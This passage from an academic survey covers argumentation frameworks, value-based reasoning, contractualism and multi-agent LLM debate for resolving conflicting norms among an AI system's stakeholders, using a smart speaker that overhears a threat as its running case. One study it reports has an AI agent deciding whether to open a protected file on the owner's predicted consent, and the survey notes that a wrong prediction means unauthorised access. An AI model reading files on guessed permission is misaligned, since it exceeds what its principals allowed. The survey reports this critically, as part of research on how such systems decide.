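Dung's theory does not specify where the arguments come from. In the model of Pigozzi and van der Torre, an argument about norms has up to three parts: a brute fact, an institutional fact that a constitutive norm derives from it, and an obligation or permission that follows from the institutional fact. At their imaginary Prestigious University, having a valid student card counts as being a student, and students must show their cards when they enter.

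The institutional fact is the reason for the duty, and people can contest the fact separately from the duty. For example, a suspension for plagiarism is a disciplinary measure, and someone under such a measure counts as not being a student. If this argument succeeds, it defeats the duties to show the card, attend courses and sit exams, because they all depend on being a student. Other conflicts don't involve a disputed status. The university requires applicants to send a certified photocopy of their passport, and in the example Chinese law forbids making one. A Chinese applicant is both an applicant and a Chinese citizen, so the conflict is between the two obligations.

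One can also object that a norm doesn't apply. In the smart home example from the earlier paper by Liao and colleagues, the home detects marijuana, and the teenager argues that nobody can infer illegal behaviour from smoking for a medical purpose. This objection denies only the step from the smoking to the conclusion that it is illegal. Logicians call such an objection an undercut, while an argument for the opposite conclusion is a rebuttal. The home then observes that the smoking is recreational, which defeats the teenager's argument, so the legal argument survives this objection.

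The 2023 version uses only rebuttals. One argument attacks another if its conclusion conflicts with the other's conclusion or with an intermediate step. The attack succeeds, and so counts as a defeat, unless the attacker is weaker than the step that it attacks. If it is weaker, the defeat goes the other way. Strength depends on the kind of argument:

- Brute facts are stronger than institutional facts and obligations.
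- Institutional facts are stronger than obligations.
- Permissions are stronger than obligations.

The first two rules prevent wishful thinking, since an obligation can't change the facts. Permissions override obligations because they express exceptions. If a therapist's permission to disclose a threat were only as strong as the duty of confidentiality, the two would defeat each other, and one of the preferred extensions would still forbid disclosure. The exception would then never clearly apply in the cases it was meant to cover. Two permissions never conflict, because a therapist can have permission both to speak and to stay silent.

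These rules don't rank stakeholders or obligations, so two conflicting obligations usually defeat each other, and something else in the graph has to resolve the conflict.

### The smart speaker at four levels

The advisor that Liao and colleagues designed is named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience. It is a component of a device and contains a model of each stakeholder's norms, because the device can't consult a legislature during a conversation. If no norm applies to a situation, the device acts as usual. If all the stakeholders' norms favour the same action, it takes that action without having to weigh arguments. For example, a smart building that detects smoke in a hospital might be able to sound the alarm or alert the nurses, and it sounds the alarm if everyone's norms favour that.

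The speaker's case is harder. Its manufacturer is registered in Norway, and the speaker collects data and has found a threat. These facts yield five arguments:

| Label | Argument | Stakeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The manufacturer made the speaker, so it must comply with the law. | law |
| Privacy | The speaker collects data, so it must protect its users' privacy. | user |
| Report | The speaker has found a threat, so it must report it. | user |
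| Collect | The speaker has found a threat, so it must collect data without permission. | manufacturer |
| Business | The manufacturer is registered in Norway, so it does business there. | manufacturer |

Liao and colleagues specify by hand which conclusions conflict. Law and Privacy defeat each other, and so do Collect and Privacy. Collect defeats Law and Privacy defeats Report, but not vice versa. The advisor then looks for an agreement at four levels.

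At level 1, each stakeholder's arguments form a separate graph. The law's graph supports complying with the law, and the manufacturer's supports collecting data. The user has two conflicting arguments, Privacy and Report, but only Privacy survives, because it defeats Report and Report does not defeat it. Comparing the three results gives three dilemmas: law against privacy, law against collecting data, and privacy against collecting data.

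At level 2, all five arguments go into one graph, which adds arrows between different stakeholders' arguments. This graph has two preferred extensions: one in which the speaker must collect data and report the threat, and one in which it must protect privacy. Report was rejected in the user's own graph, but it belongs to the first extension here because the manufacturer's argument, Collect, defends it against Privacy.

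Law is in neither extension. It can't defeat Collect, and the only argument that could defend it, Privacy, conflicts with it. The dilemmas about complying with the law have therefore disappeared, but only because neither extension includes the duty to comply.

At level 3, the advisor combines norms from different stakeholders within one argument. The manufacturer's norm about doing business in Norway and the law's norm about the GDPR together yield a sixth argument, called GDPR, for the duty to comply with that regulation. The arguments GDPR and Collect defeat each other.

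Law now has a defender against Collect, so it returns. But there are now three rival sets of obligations:

- comply with the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR
- collect data and report the threat
- comply with the GDPR and protect privacy

Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes things worse. The new argument resolves neither of the dilemmas from level 2, brings back two from level 1, and adds one between the GDPR and collecting data.

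**Level 4: norms that rank stakeholders.** The advisor has norms of its own, which depend on the facts:

- If the speaker collects data, the law takes priority over the manufacturer.
- If it has found a threat, the law takes priority over the user.
- If it has found no threat, the user takes priority over the law.

These norms also yield arguments, whose conclusions are rankings. For each of the three sets, the advisor adds the rankings that apply, uses them to remove or reverse arrows in the graph, and checks whether the set is still an extension. A further condition prevents stakeholders from activating rankings in their own favour. The law now has priority over the other two stakeholders, so Law defeats Privacy and Collect, and neither defeats it. GDPR also defeats Collect. Because Privacy is defeated, no objection to Report remains. Only the set that contains Law, Report and GDPR passes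 the test, so the speaker must comply with the law, report the threat and comply with the GDPR.

The law in this example has no norm about reporting. The speaker reports the threat because of one of the user's own norms, which the law's argument defends against the user's other norm. Under a rule that the law decides everything, the speaker would have had no instruction about the threat.

The ranking norms also let the advisor reach different decisions on different evenings. On an evening with no threat, neither Report nor Collect arises, and the user takes priority over the law. Privacy then defeats Law, and the speaker must protect privacy and comply with the GDPR. Liao and colleagues take the ranking norms as given and don't say who should write them. Those norms decide the speaker's case, so the stakeholders' dispute about precedence may become a dispute about what the advisor's norms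 should be.

### When to stop, and when a permission is enough

The advisor need not use all four levels. Liao and colleagues suggest that for sensitive applications, the stakeholders could agree to accept the result of the first level that produces no dilemma. The advisor would then combine one stakeholder's norms with a rival's judgments only when necessary, and rank stakeholders only if nothing else worked. The manufacturer might well object to level 3, for example, because its own statement about doing business in Norway creates an obligation that it never proposed.

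In general, though, Liao and colleagues expect better recommendations from higher levels, because these take more arguments and objections into account. If a dilemma remains even at level 4, the advisor can leave the choice to the device or pass on the obligations from as many extensions as it can combine without a dilemma. They don't settle which extensions the advisor should choose.

A small change in the law would have resolved the speaker's case at level 3. Suppose that instead of a norm about the GDPR, the law has one permitting companies that do business in Norway not to protect their users' privacy. As before, the argument for this permission needs the manufacturer's norm to establish that the manufacturer does business there, so the argument appears only when the advisor pools the norms. Because permissions override obligations, it defeats Privacy without being defeated in return.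 According to Liao and colleagues, it also defeats Collect. Law and Report then survive, so the speaker must comply with the law and report the threat.

But the listed conflicts don't support the defeat of Collect, since a permission not to protect privacy doesn't conflict with collecting data. If the permission defeats only Privacy, nothing protects Law from Collect, and the speaker must collect data and report the threat. Either way there is just one preferred extension, so level 3 has no dilemma, but the speaker's duties depend on whether Collect is defeated.

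One legal norm therefore resolves every dilemma at level 3, while another adds more. Liao and colleagues do not identify conditions that would guarantee a resolution at each level. Until someone does, a designer has to work through each case to find out whether the stakeholders will reach an agreement.

### How much the coding decides

Collecting data without permission defeats complying with the law, but oddly not the reverse. If the speaker can't do both, one would expect the conflict to run both ways. Whether the law has any influence at level 2 depends on the missing reverse arrow. With it, Law could defend itself there, and there would be three rival sets instead of two: comply with the law and report, collect data and report, or protect privacy.

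The conflict between complying with the law and protecting privacy has an even larger effect. Complying with data protection law is largely a way of protecting privacy. If a designer treats these two duties as compatible and changes nothing else, the law still takes priority over both other stakeholders at level 4, and Law and GDPR still defeat Collect. But Privacy now survives, because the only argument left against it is Collect, which is defeated. Privacy defeats Report, so the speaker must comply with the law, comply with the GDPR and protect privacy, and it doesn't report the planned killings. The law's priority over the user makes no difference, because their norms no longer conflict.

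The example would then need a norm that ranks the user's duty to report above the user's duty of privacy. The advisor's norms can't do this because they rank stakeholders, and both duties come from the same stakeholder. Liao and colleagues allow a designer to add priorities between obligations, but their example doesn't include any.

Rejecting an argument can also discard too much. In the original result, Privacy fails completely, although the speaker could report the threat and keep the rest of the conversation private. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) notes that argumentation can only admit one or the other of two conflicting norms, and proposes a method that can also modify norms. Modifying the privacy norm to cover everything except threats would avoid the problem, as in Li's method for revising institutions.

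### Comparing arguments with several steps

A ranking of stakeholders doesn't yet determine which argument is stronger if arguments draw on several norms. da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and colleagues (2017), in *Handling Norms in Multi-Agent System by Means of Formal Argumentation*, discuss an example by Jörg Hansen. You are going to a party and have received three instructions, here in order of priority:

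1. Your mother says that if you drink, you must not drive.
2. Your best friend says that if you go to the party, you must drive your friends.
3. An acquaintance says that if you go to the party, you must have a drink.

One argument leads from the party to the conclusion that you must drink, and from there to the conclusion that you must not drive. The other leads directly to the conclusion that you must drive. Under the last-link principle, the strength of an argument depends on its final norm. Your mother's norm against driving outranks your friend's norm that you must drive, so you should drink and not drive. Under the weakest-link principle, an argument is only as strong as its lowest-ranking norm. The argument against driving relies on the acquaintance's norm that you must drink, which ranks below your friend's norm, so you should drink and drive.

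Da Costa Pereira and colleagues report that, whenever the norms have a complete ranking, these principles give the same results as two older methods. The weakest-link principle matches a method that repeatedly applies the highest-ranking norm that is applicable and causes no contradiction. The last-link principle matches one that guesses the outcome, treats every norm that applies in that outcome as unconditional, and checks whether the ranking yields the same outcome. One can therefore express some ranking methods as argument graphs and use these to explain the methods' results.

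The Jiminy advisor would not build the longer argument, because it derives obligations only from facts, not from other obligations. Before the party, it would tell you to drink and to drive, and would find no dilemma, because your mother's norm would apply only after you had a drink. Liao and colleagues exclude chains of obligations because such chains lead to well-known paradoxes and more demanding computations, but an advisor meant to plan ahead would need some of them.

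At level 4, Liao and colleagues compare two arguments by setting aside the stakeholders they share. One argument is stronger if it has at least one stakeholder left and each of these outranks every stakeholder the other has left. An argument can therefore become stronger merely by relying on an additional stakeholder. For example, GDPR uses norms from the law and the manufacturer, while Collect uses only the manufacturer's. Once the manufacturer is set aside, Collect has no stakeholder left for the law to outrank, so the condition holds automatically. GDPR would defeat Collect even if the advisor ranked the manufacturer above the law.

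### Explaining a decision from the graph

People who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Suppose the user asks why the speaker reported the conversation instead of protecting the household's privacy. Such an explanation is contrastive, and one can read it off the graph by following the arrows backwards:

1. The speaker found a threat, and one of the user's own norms requires it to report threats.
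2. The only objection to reporting was the duty to protect privacy.
3. The duty to comply with the law defeated that objection, because the law takes priority over the user when there is a threat.
4. No argument defeats the duty to comply with the law.

The speaker can give this as a dialogue, stopping when the user has heard enough. It can also go back to the norms and facts behind each argument, or list the rival sets from level 3 and explain why each failed. If the agents had only voted, the speaker could only tell the user that reporting had more support. Liao and colleagues point out that the GDPR gives people affected by automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. They think a formal proof of how a system behaves may satisfy a regulator but doesn't explain anything to ordinary people.

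The explanation also helps the user see where to object. The user may ask why, in the third step, complying with the law should conflict with privacy. The conflict is there because a designer entered it by hand, and the user can contest that coding. This would be much harder if the speaker had only announced its decision. However, the graph can't supply a justification that nobody put into it, so if the designer had no good reason for an arrow, the explanation ends there.

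### Values and audiences

Two people may understand each other's arguments perfectly and still disagree. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* gives the example of a debate about income tax. One person wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other opposes this because enterprise deserves a reward. Each can accept that the other has a point, but they rank equality and enterprise differently. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon follows the philosopher Chaïm Perelman in holding that argument in such disputes serves to persuade rather than to prove.

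In this approach, each argument promotes or protects a value. An audience is defined by its ranking of the values, and an attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, recall that if no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments with the same value, every audience has exactly one preferred extension, and it isn't empty. The audience's ranking then determines which arguments it accepts.

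Some arguments survive under every ranking. Bench-Capon calls these objectively acceptable and illustrates them with a case from the philosophy of law. Hal, who has diabetes, has an accident that isn't his fault and loses his insulin. Before falling into a coma, he enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, and takes some of hers. The dispute has six arguments:

| Label | Argument | Value | Attacks |
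|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Hal may use another person's property to save his life. | life | Theft, Limit |
| Compensation | Hal must replace the insulin. | property | Necessity, Danger |
| Poverty | Hal may take the insulin even if he can't pay, since nobody should die from poverty. | life | Compensation |
| Theft | Need is no defence against theft, even for a starving person who steals food. | property | Poverty |
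| Danger | Hal endangers Carla's life by using her insulin. | life | Necessity |
| Limit | Nobody may save their own life by endangering another's. | life | Poverty |

If an audience ranks life above property, Compensation can't defeat Danger, so Danger survives and defeats Necessity. With Necessity defeated, Theft and Limit survive. Limit defeats Poverty, the only objection to Compensation, so Compensation survives too. If the audience ranks property above life, Compensation and Theft survive immediately. Compensation defeats Danger and Necessity, and Limit survives because Necessity was the only objection to it.

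Compensation, Theft and Limit therefore survive under both rankings, while Necessity and Poverty survive under neither. Bench-Capon concludes that Hal may take the insulin only if he replaces it before Carla needs it. Even someone who values life far above property has to accept this duty, although the argument for it appeals to property.

This guarantee depends on attacks that can fail without a counterattack. Bench-Capon proves that if three arguments form a cycle and two share a value, the third is accepted under either ranking of the two values. In the earlier cycle, the argument for the household attacks the one for the police, which attacks the one for silence, which attacks the one for the household. If the arguments for the household and the police promote safety, and the argument for silence protects privacy, the argument for silence is always accepted. But an audience that ranks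 privacy first also accepts the argument for calling the police, because the argument for silence defeats the one for the household. Accepting both makes sense if it means granting that each has a point, but a speaker can't act on both, because it can't call the police and stay silent.

Liao and colleagues' rule can repair this by letting an argument defeat any weaker argument that attacks it. The speaker then stays silent if privacy ranks first and alerts the household if safety does. Each ranking gives it a clear instruction, but no option survives under both any longer.

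Values can also help to choose between whole extensions. The marijuana case in the earlier paper by Liao and colleagues has two preferred extensions, one in favour of alerting the police and one against. The paper ranks the values, from most to least important, as legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. The extension in favour promotes legality and health, while the extension against promotes health and the other four values. Under one rule, a set of values wins if, for each value in the rival set, it has one that is at least as important. The extension in favour then wins because it includes legality, and the home alerts the police. If one instead compares the sets by their least important values, they tie, because both include health. Agents who accept the same ranking of values can therefore still disagree about how to compare sets of them.

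Some researchers use numerical weights instead of rankings. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) assigns weights to the assessment of a medical situation and, where needed, to the possible solutions, and applies the method to a dilemma about a patient. Weights can express that one consideration matters slightly more than another, which a ranking can't, but someone has to justify the numbers.

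Bench-Capon and Modgil use values to explain why norms exist and when an agent should break them. A designer can't foresee every situation, and an agent given only the norm can't recognise when following it would defeat its purpose. An agent that is also given the values the norm serves can compare what compliance and violation would achieve. This requires an acceptable ranking of the values, but stakeholders may rank them differently. Each stakeholder then gets a different graph of defeats from the same arguments. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) studies how to combine these graphs, which is again a problem of social choice.

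An argument that survives every ranking avoids this problem, but such an argument may not exist. If the only arguments about a private threat are that reporting protects lives and that silence protects privacy, each audience reaches an answer, but people with different priorities reach opposite ones. The same happens in Hal's case if Carla is a pharmacist instead of a diabetic. Danger no longer applies, so those who put life first accept that Hal may take the insulin without compensation, while those who put property first say he must compensate her.

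A new argument can restore the agreement. Someone might object that other diabetics depend on Carla's supply, so Hal is endangering them. Hal's defender replies that Carla has plenty in stock, but Hal couldn't have known this when he took the insulin. With these arguments in the graph, the duty to compensate Carla again survives under both rankings. The people who disagreed about life and property didn't have to change their priorities to agree on this duty, but someone had to raise the argument about the other diabetics.

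## Reasoning toward norms that everyone could accept

People with different priorities can still agree on a norm, as they did in Hal's case. Contractualism holds that a group should adopt the norms its members would agree to, for reasons, under suitable conditions.

For the smart speaker, a candidate norm might be "keep conversations private, but if one contains a credible threat to someone's life, report that part and nothing else". The user keeps almost all of their privacy, the manufacturer can act in an emergency, and the legislator gets a narrow exception that a court can review. Someone planning a murder would object, but contractualists who follow T. M. Scanlon ask whether anyone could *reasonably* reject a norm, and wanting to kill undetected isn't a reasonable ground for rejecting it. The potential victims count too, although they aren't users, manufacturers or legislators.

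### Norms instead of a ranking of all outcomes

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, defend contractualism against the view that AI systems should satisfy everyone's preferences added together. The best-known argument for adding them up is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a number for each outcome (its utility) can represent them. Suppose that the AI system's preferences obey the axioms too, that everyone has the same beliefs, and that the system prefers *x* to *y* whenever every person does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

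U(*x*) = w₁U₁(*x*) + w₂U₂(*x*) + … + wₙUₙ(*x*)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that someone who didn't know which person they would become should consider each equally likely. But these require a common scale for different people's utilities, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that one exists without further moral assumptions. Even a single person may find two options incomparable. They add that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartial planner for all humanity has an incentive to do so.

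Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that stakeholders negotiate norms for each kind of AI system, according to its role. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, for example, and assistants would avoid harmful language. They expect agreement on norms to be much easier than agreement on a ranking of all outcomes. A norm covers a limited range of conduct, and people can accept it for different reasons. A system also has less to learn if it only has to respect a few constraints, not predict everyone's preferences.

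Contractualism can also protect a minority. Most users, if asked, may say they would enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might still have a veto, because respecting them requires taking their claim seriously.

This is a good argument against adding up utilities, but a weaker one against voting. Seven agents can vote on whether to report a recording without ranking all outcomes or comparing their utilities. General norms may also be easy to accept only because they leave open hard cases such as the private threat. The stakeholders would still have to negotiate the exception, which is what they disagreed about.

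### When no agreement is reached

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer this worry in several ways. An AI system could follow norms that the stakeholders *would* agree to, even if they never negotiate. This can also fill gaps in real agreements, which never cover every case. If a system has little effect on outsiders, the stakeholders don't need a common norm and can each run their own system. For example, one household could have its speaker announce every visitor while its neighbours turn this feature off.

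Disagreement is more dangerous when a system can harm others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that disagreement could then lead to destructive conflict or exploitation, but they hope the parties would at least negotiate minimal safety standards. They also point out that adding up preferences doesn't avoid the problem, since people would disagree even more about how to weight them.

The private threat is one of these dangerous cases, because strangers could die if a household keeps quiet. The decision therefore can't be left to each household. Hypothetical agreement could provide a norm, but someone has to work out what people would agree to, and the stakeholders may dispute the answer just as they disputed the norms.

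### Cheaper substitutes for a negotiation

Even if people could agree, they can't meet every time a speaker records something. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, therefore propose that AI systems approximate the ideal agreement with resource-rational procedures, which make efficient use of limited time, information and computing power.

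One way to define the ideal is the Nash bargaining solution. For each arrangement, one takes each person's gain compared with having no agreement and multiplies these gains together. The arrangement with the largest product wins. Here is an invented example:

| Arrangement | User's gain | Manufacturer's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report every threat to the police | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
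| Alert the household first, then the police if nobody responds | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Never report | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

The sum favours never reporting, while the product favours the compromise, because a product is small when anyone gains very little. But the result depends on what each party could do without an agreement. If the user could buy a rival speaker worth 3, the user's gain from every arrangement would fall by 3. The first arrangement would then leave the user worse off than buying the rival speaker, the compromise would have a product of 4, and never reporting would have the highest product, 6. The party with the better alternative gets the arrangement it prefers, so many contractualists also require a fair starting point.

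Levine and colleagues simplify the ideal in two directions. The system can simulate a negotiation or reuse an earlier result instead of bringing people together. The parties can also settle something more general than a single case. Combining these gives nine procedures:

| What the parties settle | People negotiate | The system simulates | The system reuses a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | A meeting of everyone affected | Virtual bargaining: predict what they would agree to | Precedent |
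| How much each person's welfare counts | A public health body sets weights | Infer what weight an action would seem to give each person | Stored weights |
| A rule for many cases | A legislature | Universalization: imagine that everyone followed the rule | Stored rule |

Stored rules suit familiar cases with low stakes, and simulations suit unusual or important ones. Actual negotiation is most useful when a new situation affects many parties and needs a definite agreement. The system should choose the procedure with the highest expected Nash product, minus a penalty for the resources the procedure uses. Suppose a stored rule forbids the speaker to report, which gives a product of 9, and applying it carries a penalty of 1. A simulation would find the compromise, which has a product of 16, with a penalty of 4. The system should run the simulation, because 16 − 4 = 12 is higher than 9 − 1 =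 8.

However, this formula needs a common scale of utility, which the Nash product alone does not. Doubling one person's numbers doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged, but after subtracting a penalty for thinking, the order can depend on the units. If one measured the user's gains in units four times as large, the products would be 2.25 and 4. Subtracting the penalties would leave 1.25 for following the rule and 0 for the alternative, so the speaker should follow the rule instead. When the system decides how hard to think, it therefore has to make the comparison of utilities that contractualists wanted to avoid.

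Levine and colleagues tested a simpler version by giving four language models instructions on how to reason. The main test had 120 easy cases, where following a rule was best, and 120 hard ones, where breaking it would benefit everyone. In one case, an AI agent must decide whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when it can't reach the collaborator who owns the file. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did badly on the hard cases. Those told to simulate a negotiation were almost perfect on both sets but produced the most text. Those told to choose a method based on the stakes and how unusual the case was came in between.

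Levine and colleagues wrote the cases themselves and decided the correct answers by asking what the parties would agree to. The near-perfect scores show that models can apply this method, but not that real people would accept the results. If an agent reads a file because it wrongly predicts that the owner would consent, it has read the file without permission.

A stored rule has an advantage over a norm that is simply given in a profile, because the system can go back to the agreement behind the rule. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours have accepted invitations to a New Year's party and agreed to the noise. The reason for the ban no longer applies, so the system can make an exception even though nobody wrote one.

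### Thick models of value

To find such exceptions, a system needs to know why people hold their norms. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preference orderings leave out these reasons. For example, one group may rank free speech above content moderation because free speech helps people find the truth, while another ranks moderation higher to protect human dignity. The groups could debate these reasons, but the orderings record only the rankings, so the disagreement looks like a difference in taste. Orderings inferred from behaviour also can't distinguish what someone values from an addiction or a response to social pressure.

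Writing values down as plain text doesn't solve this either. If the instruction is "be helpful" and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, helping might mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty, so a language model may interpret it differently each time.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value or norm and represent how values relate to each other. A model may require, for example, that a value be part of living well instead of a means to something else, or that a norm be one a community actually practises. It may also represent one value as an improvement on another. If honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the other person might explain when each should come first. These models resemble a grammar, which restricts the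 form of sentences but not what people say with them.

In moral graph elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model first interviews participants. They considered how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is thinking about an abortion. Some wanted it to tell her not to, because of the Bible. When the interviewer asked what they would pay attention to when choosing, they mentioned whether the girl could consult trusted mentors and connect the decision to her own faith. Participants then judged whether someone becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. These judgments form the arrows of a graph, and an algorithm uses them to look for the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% found the process and the result fair, even if their own value wasn't among those judged wisest.

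This is encouraging, because people who would have voted for opposite answers may accept the same considerations. But the method discards part of what they said. Someone who thinks scripture settles the question might not regard access to mentors as the real reason for their view. The designers chose what could count as a value, and a language model conducted the interviews, so either could have influenced the common ground.

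### Training language models to negotiate

Other systems let language models negotiate in ordinary language. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained Qwen3-14B by having it negotiate with a frozen copy of itself. Another model wrote 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposing roles, such as one that aims to keep costs low and one that aims to make quality as high as possible. The two copies had up to seven rounds to agree on a plan. GPT-4o-mini judged whether they had agreed and scored the final answer from 0 to 5, with failed negotiations scoring 0. Training then made the dialogues that led to higher scores more likely.

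The scores measured "Collective Agency", an aim that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. For comparison, Anantaprayoon and colleagues used the original model and a version trained for the same aim without negotiation. GPT-5.2 judged which model resolved 100 new conflicts better, and only verdicts that stayed the same when the answers changed places counted. The columns give win rates when the models always chose the likeliest next word and when they chose with some randomness:

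| First model against second | Likeliest word | Some randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by negotiation against original | 57.1% | 63.0% |
| Trained by negotiation against trained alone | 67.7% | 72.8% |
| Trained alone against original | 39.8% | 41.8% |

Training alone made the model worse at resolving conflicts, while training by negotiation made it better. The first result in the table is uncertain because it varied by almost ten percentage points between runs. The average number of rounds also fell from about 2.1 to 1.6, though Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise. They didn't test which part of the training caused the improvement.

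One of the dilemmas shows how hard it is to judge such answers. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The model trained by negotiation recommends guiding the client to confess to the authorities, on the grounds that this "ensures" that the innocent person goes free. It doesn't, because the client may refuse, leaving the therapist with the original dilemma. The judge criticised the original model's answer for making the same excessive promise, but still preferred the new answer.

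### Drafting statements and choosing between them

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in 2024. It combines reasoning in language with something like a vote. People write their views on a question. One language model drafts several group statements, and a second predicts how much each participant would endorse each draft. The system combines the predicted rankings to select a statement, the participants criticise it, and the process repeats.

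*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements, and that these included dissenting views as well as the majority's. According to *Habermolt* (2026), the machine received better ratings than human mediators in a large British study.

The drafting step can produce a position that nobody submitted, which a vote on fixed options can't do. But selecting statements by predicted endorsement may favour vague ones. "The speaker should respect privacy and take threats seriously" might please everyone without telling the speaker what to do. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes Volpe's objection that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, so optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests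 instead a statement that sets out what the group agrees on and where it still disagrees. The group can then vote on or negotiate the remaining disagreements.

### Debate against majority voting

If discussion among language models improves decisions, it should do better than a majority vote among models that answer separately. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested this in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, majority voting was right 76.9% of the time on average, against 73.8% for the best form of debate and 72.1% for a single copy. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%.

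Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose an agent's belief works like an urn of 10 balls, 6 of which stand for the correct answer. The agent gives the correct answer with probability 0.6, and so do the others. After hearing five answers, it adds a matching ball for each. On average 3 of the 5 will be correct, so the expected share of correct balls is (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), which is still 0.6. An individual debate may make the agents' beliefs more or less accurate, but on average they don't improve.

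The proof assumes that agents respond to each other's answers and give no extra weight to a good reason, which defenders of deliberation would reject. But the agents in the experiments could read each other's reasoning, and their average accuracy still hardly changed over the rounds.

We can learn little about norms from these tasks, though. Six of the seven sets covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The seventh tested predictions of which of two responses people had preferred. Some forms of debate were more accurate than voting on this set, by 54.0% to 49.7% with Llama, but neither method did much better than guessing, which would be right about half the time.

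Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, had models discuss reasoning and knowledge tasks, none of which involved norms, and then either vote or continue until enough of them agreed. Voting did 13.2% better on the reasoning tasks, mostly because of its results on reading comprehension and murder mysteries, while consensus did 2.8% better on the knowledge tasks.

Experiments that do involve norms have made other comparisons. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) used stories about etiquette from 75 countries. Two small models debated whether a character had behaved properly, and if they still disagreed, a larger model decided. This method was more accurate than the small models alone for 20 of 21 pairs, but only two pairs matched the larger model's accuracy on its own. The models also received the relevant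 norm in advance, so they had to apply it to a story but not reconcile it with another norm.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) comes closer to a real conflict of values. Three models debated who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit, chosen because people had disagreed about them. The disputes have no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether debate or voting is better, but it does show how the models came to agree. When both models in a debate answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 was much more likely to conform, and the order of speaking strongly affected its verdicts, though who speaks first shouldn't matter to a good argument.

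### Whose agreement is it?

A language model can write a persuasive argument with a missing step, and an ordinary discussion includes no check for this. Agents may also agree because of the underlying model's leanings rather than the stakeholders' reasons. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 710 ethical disputes and 1,044 questions from the news. Each agent started with some of the facts and an initial position. After three rounds of discussion, the agents' positions had converged, and between 22% and 72% of the important facts had disappeared from their answers. In 59% to 76% of cases, the majority's final position matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly.

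Some of this is to be expected. A summary has to leave out details, and a group may reach the model's usual answer because the evidence supports it. But when GPT-4.1 agents went through three rounds on the news questions without hearing from each other, they lost only 19% of the important facts, compared with 68% in a full discussion. In another test, Wan and colleagues chose clear cases that a single model had judged correctly, and the group got 19% of them wrong. Some of these errors might have occurred if the model had just been asked again.

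Discussion can also change moral views. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that all six models tested were more willing to accept directly harming one person to benefit others after discussing it in groups. Human groups show a similar shift. A stakeholder whose norm protects individuals would therefore have reason to object to group discussion as a procedure.

One response is to mix different models. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, groups of models from three companies kept 60% of the important facts, compared with 36% for three models from the same company. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved their disagreement but didn't keep many more facts. Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared record of the evidence and checking it before the agents reach agreement.

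Another reply is to check the reasoning. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that asking models to deliberate usually made their responses fit their stated values slightly less well. It also describes a system that compares the reasoning with these values, repairs the reasoning, and then checks the final response. This can detect when a model departs from a value, but the checker is also a language model. An argument graph offers a stricter test once someone has translated the text into explicit norms.

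People can also make the final check themselves. Levine and colleagues suggest having AI debaters represent the stakeholders and letting a human committee accept or reject the result. The Habermas Machine shows its statements to the people whose views it combines. These people may overlook a bad argument, but they can at least say when a statement isn't what they meant.

Majority voting doesn't remove a model's leanings either. Choi and colleagues prove that voting becomes more reliable as the number of agents grows, assuming each agent is more likely to give the correct answer than any other. If five copies of a model share a bias against reporting private conversations, a vote will strengthen it. The speaker's stakeholders would do better to supply their own norms and objections than to let copies of one model guess them, whether the copies then vote or debate.

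## Do logical methods escape impossibility theorems and manipulation?

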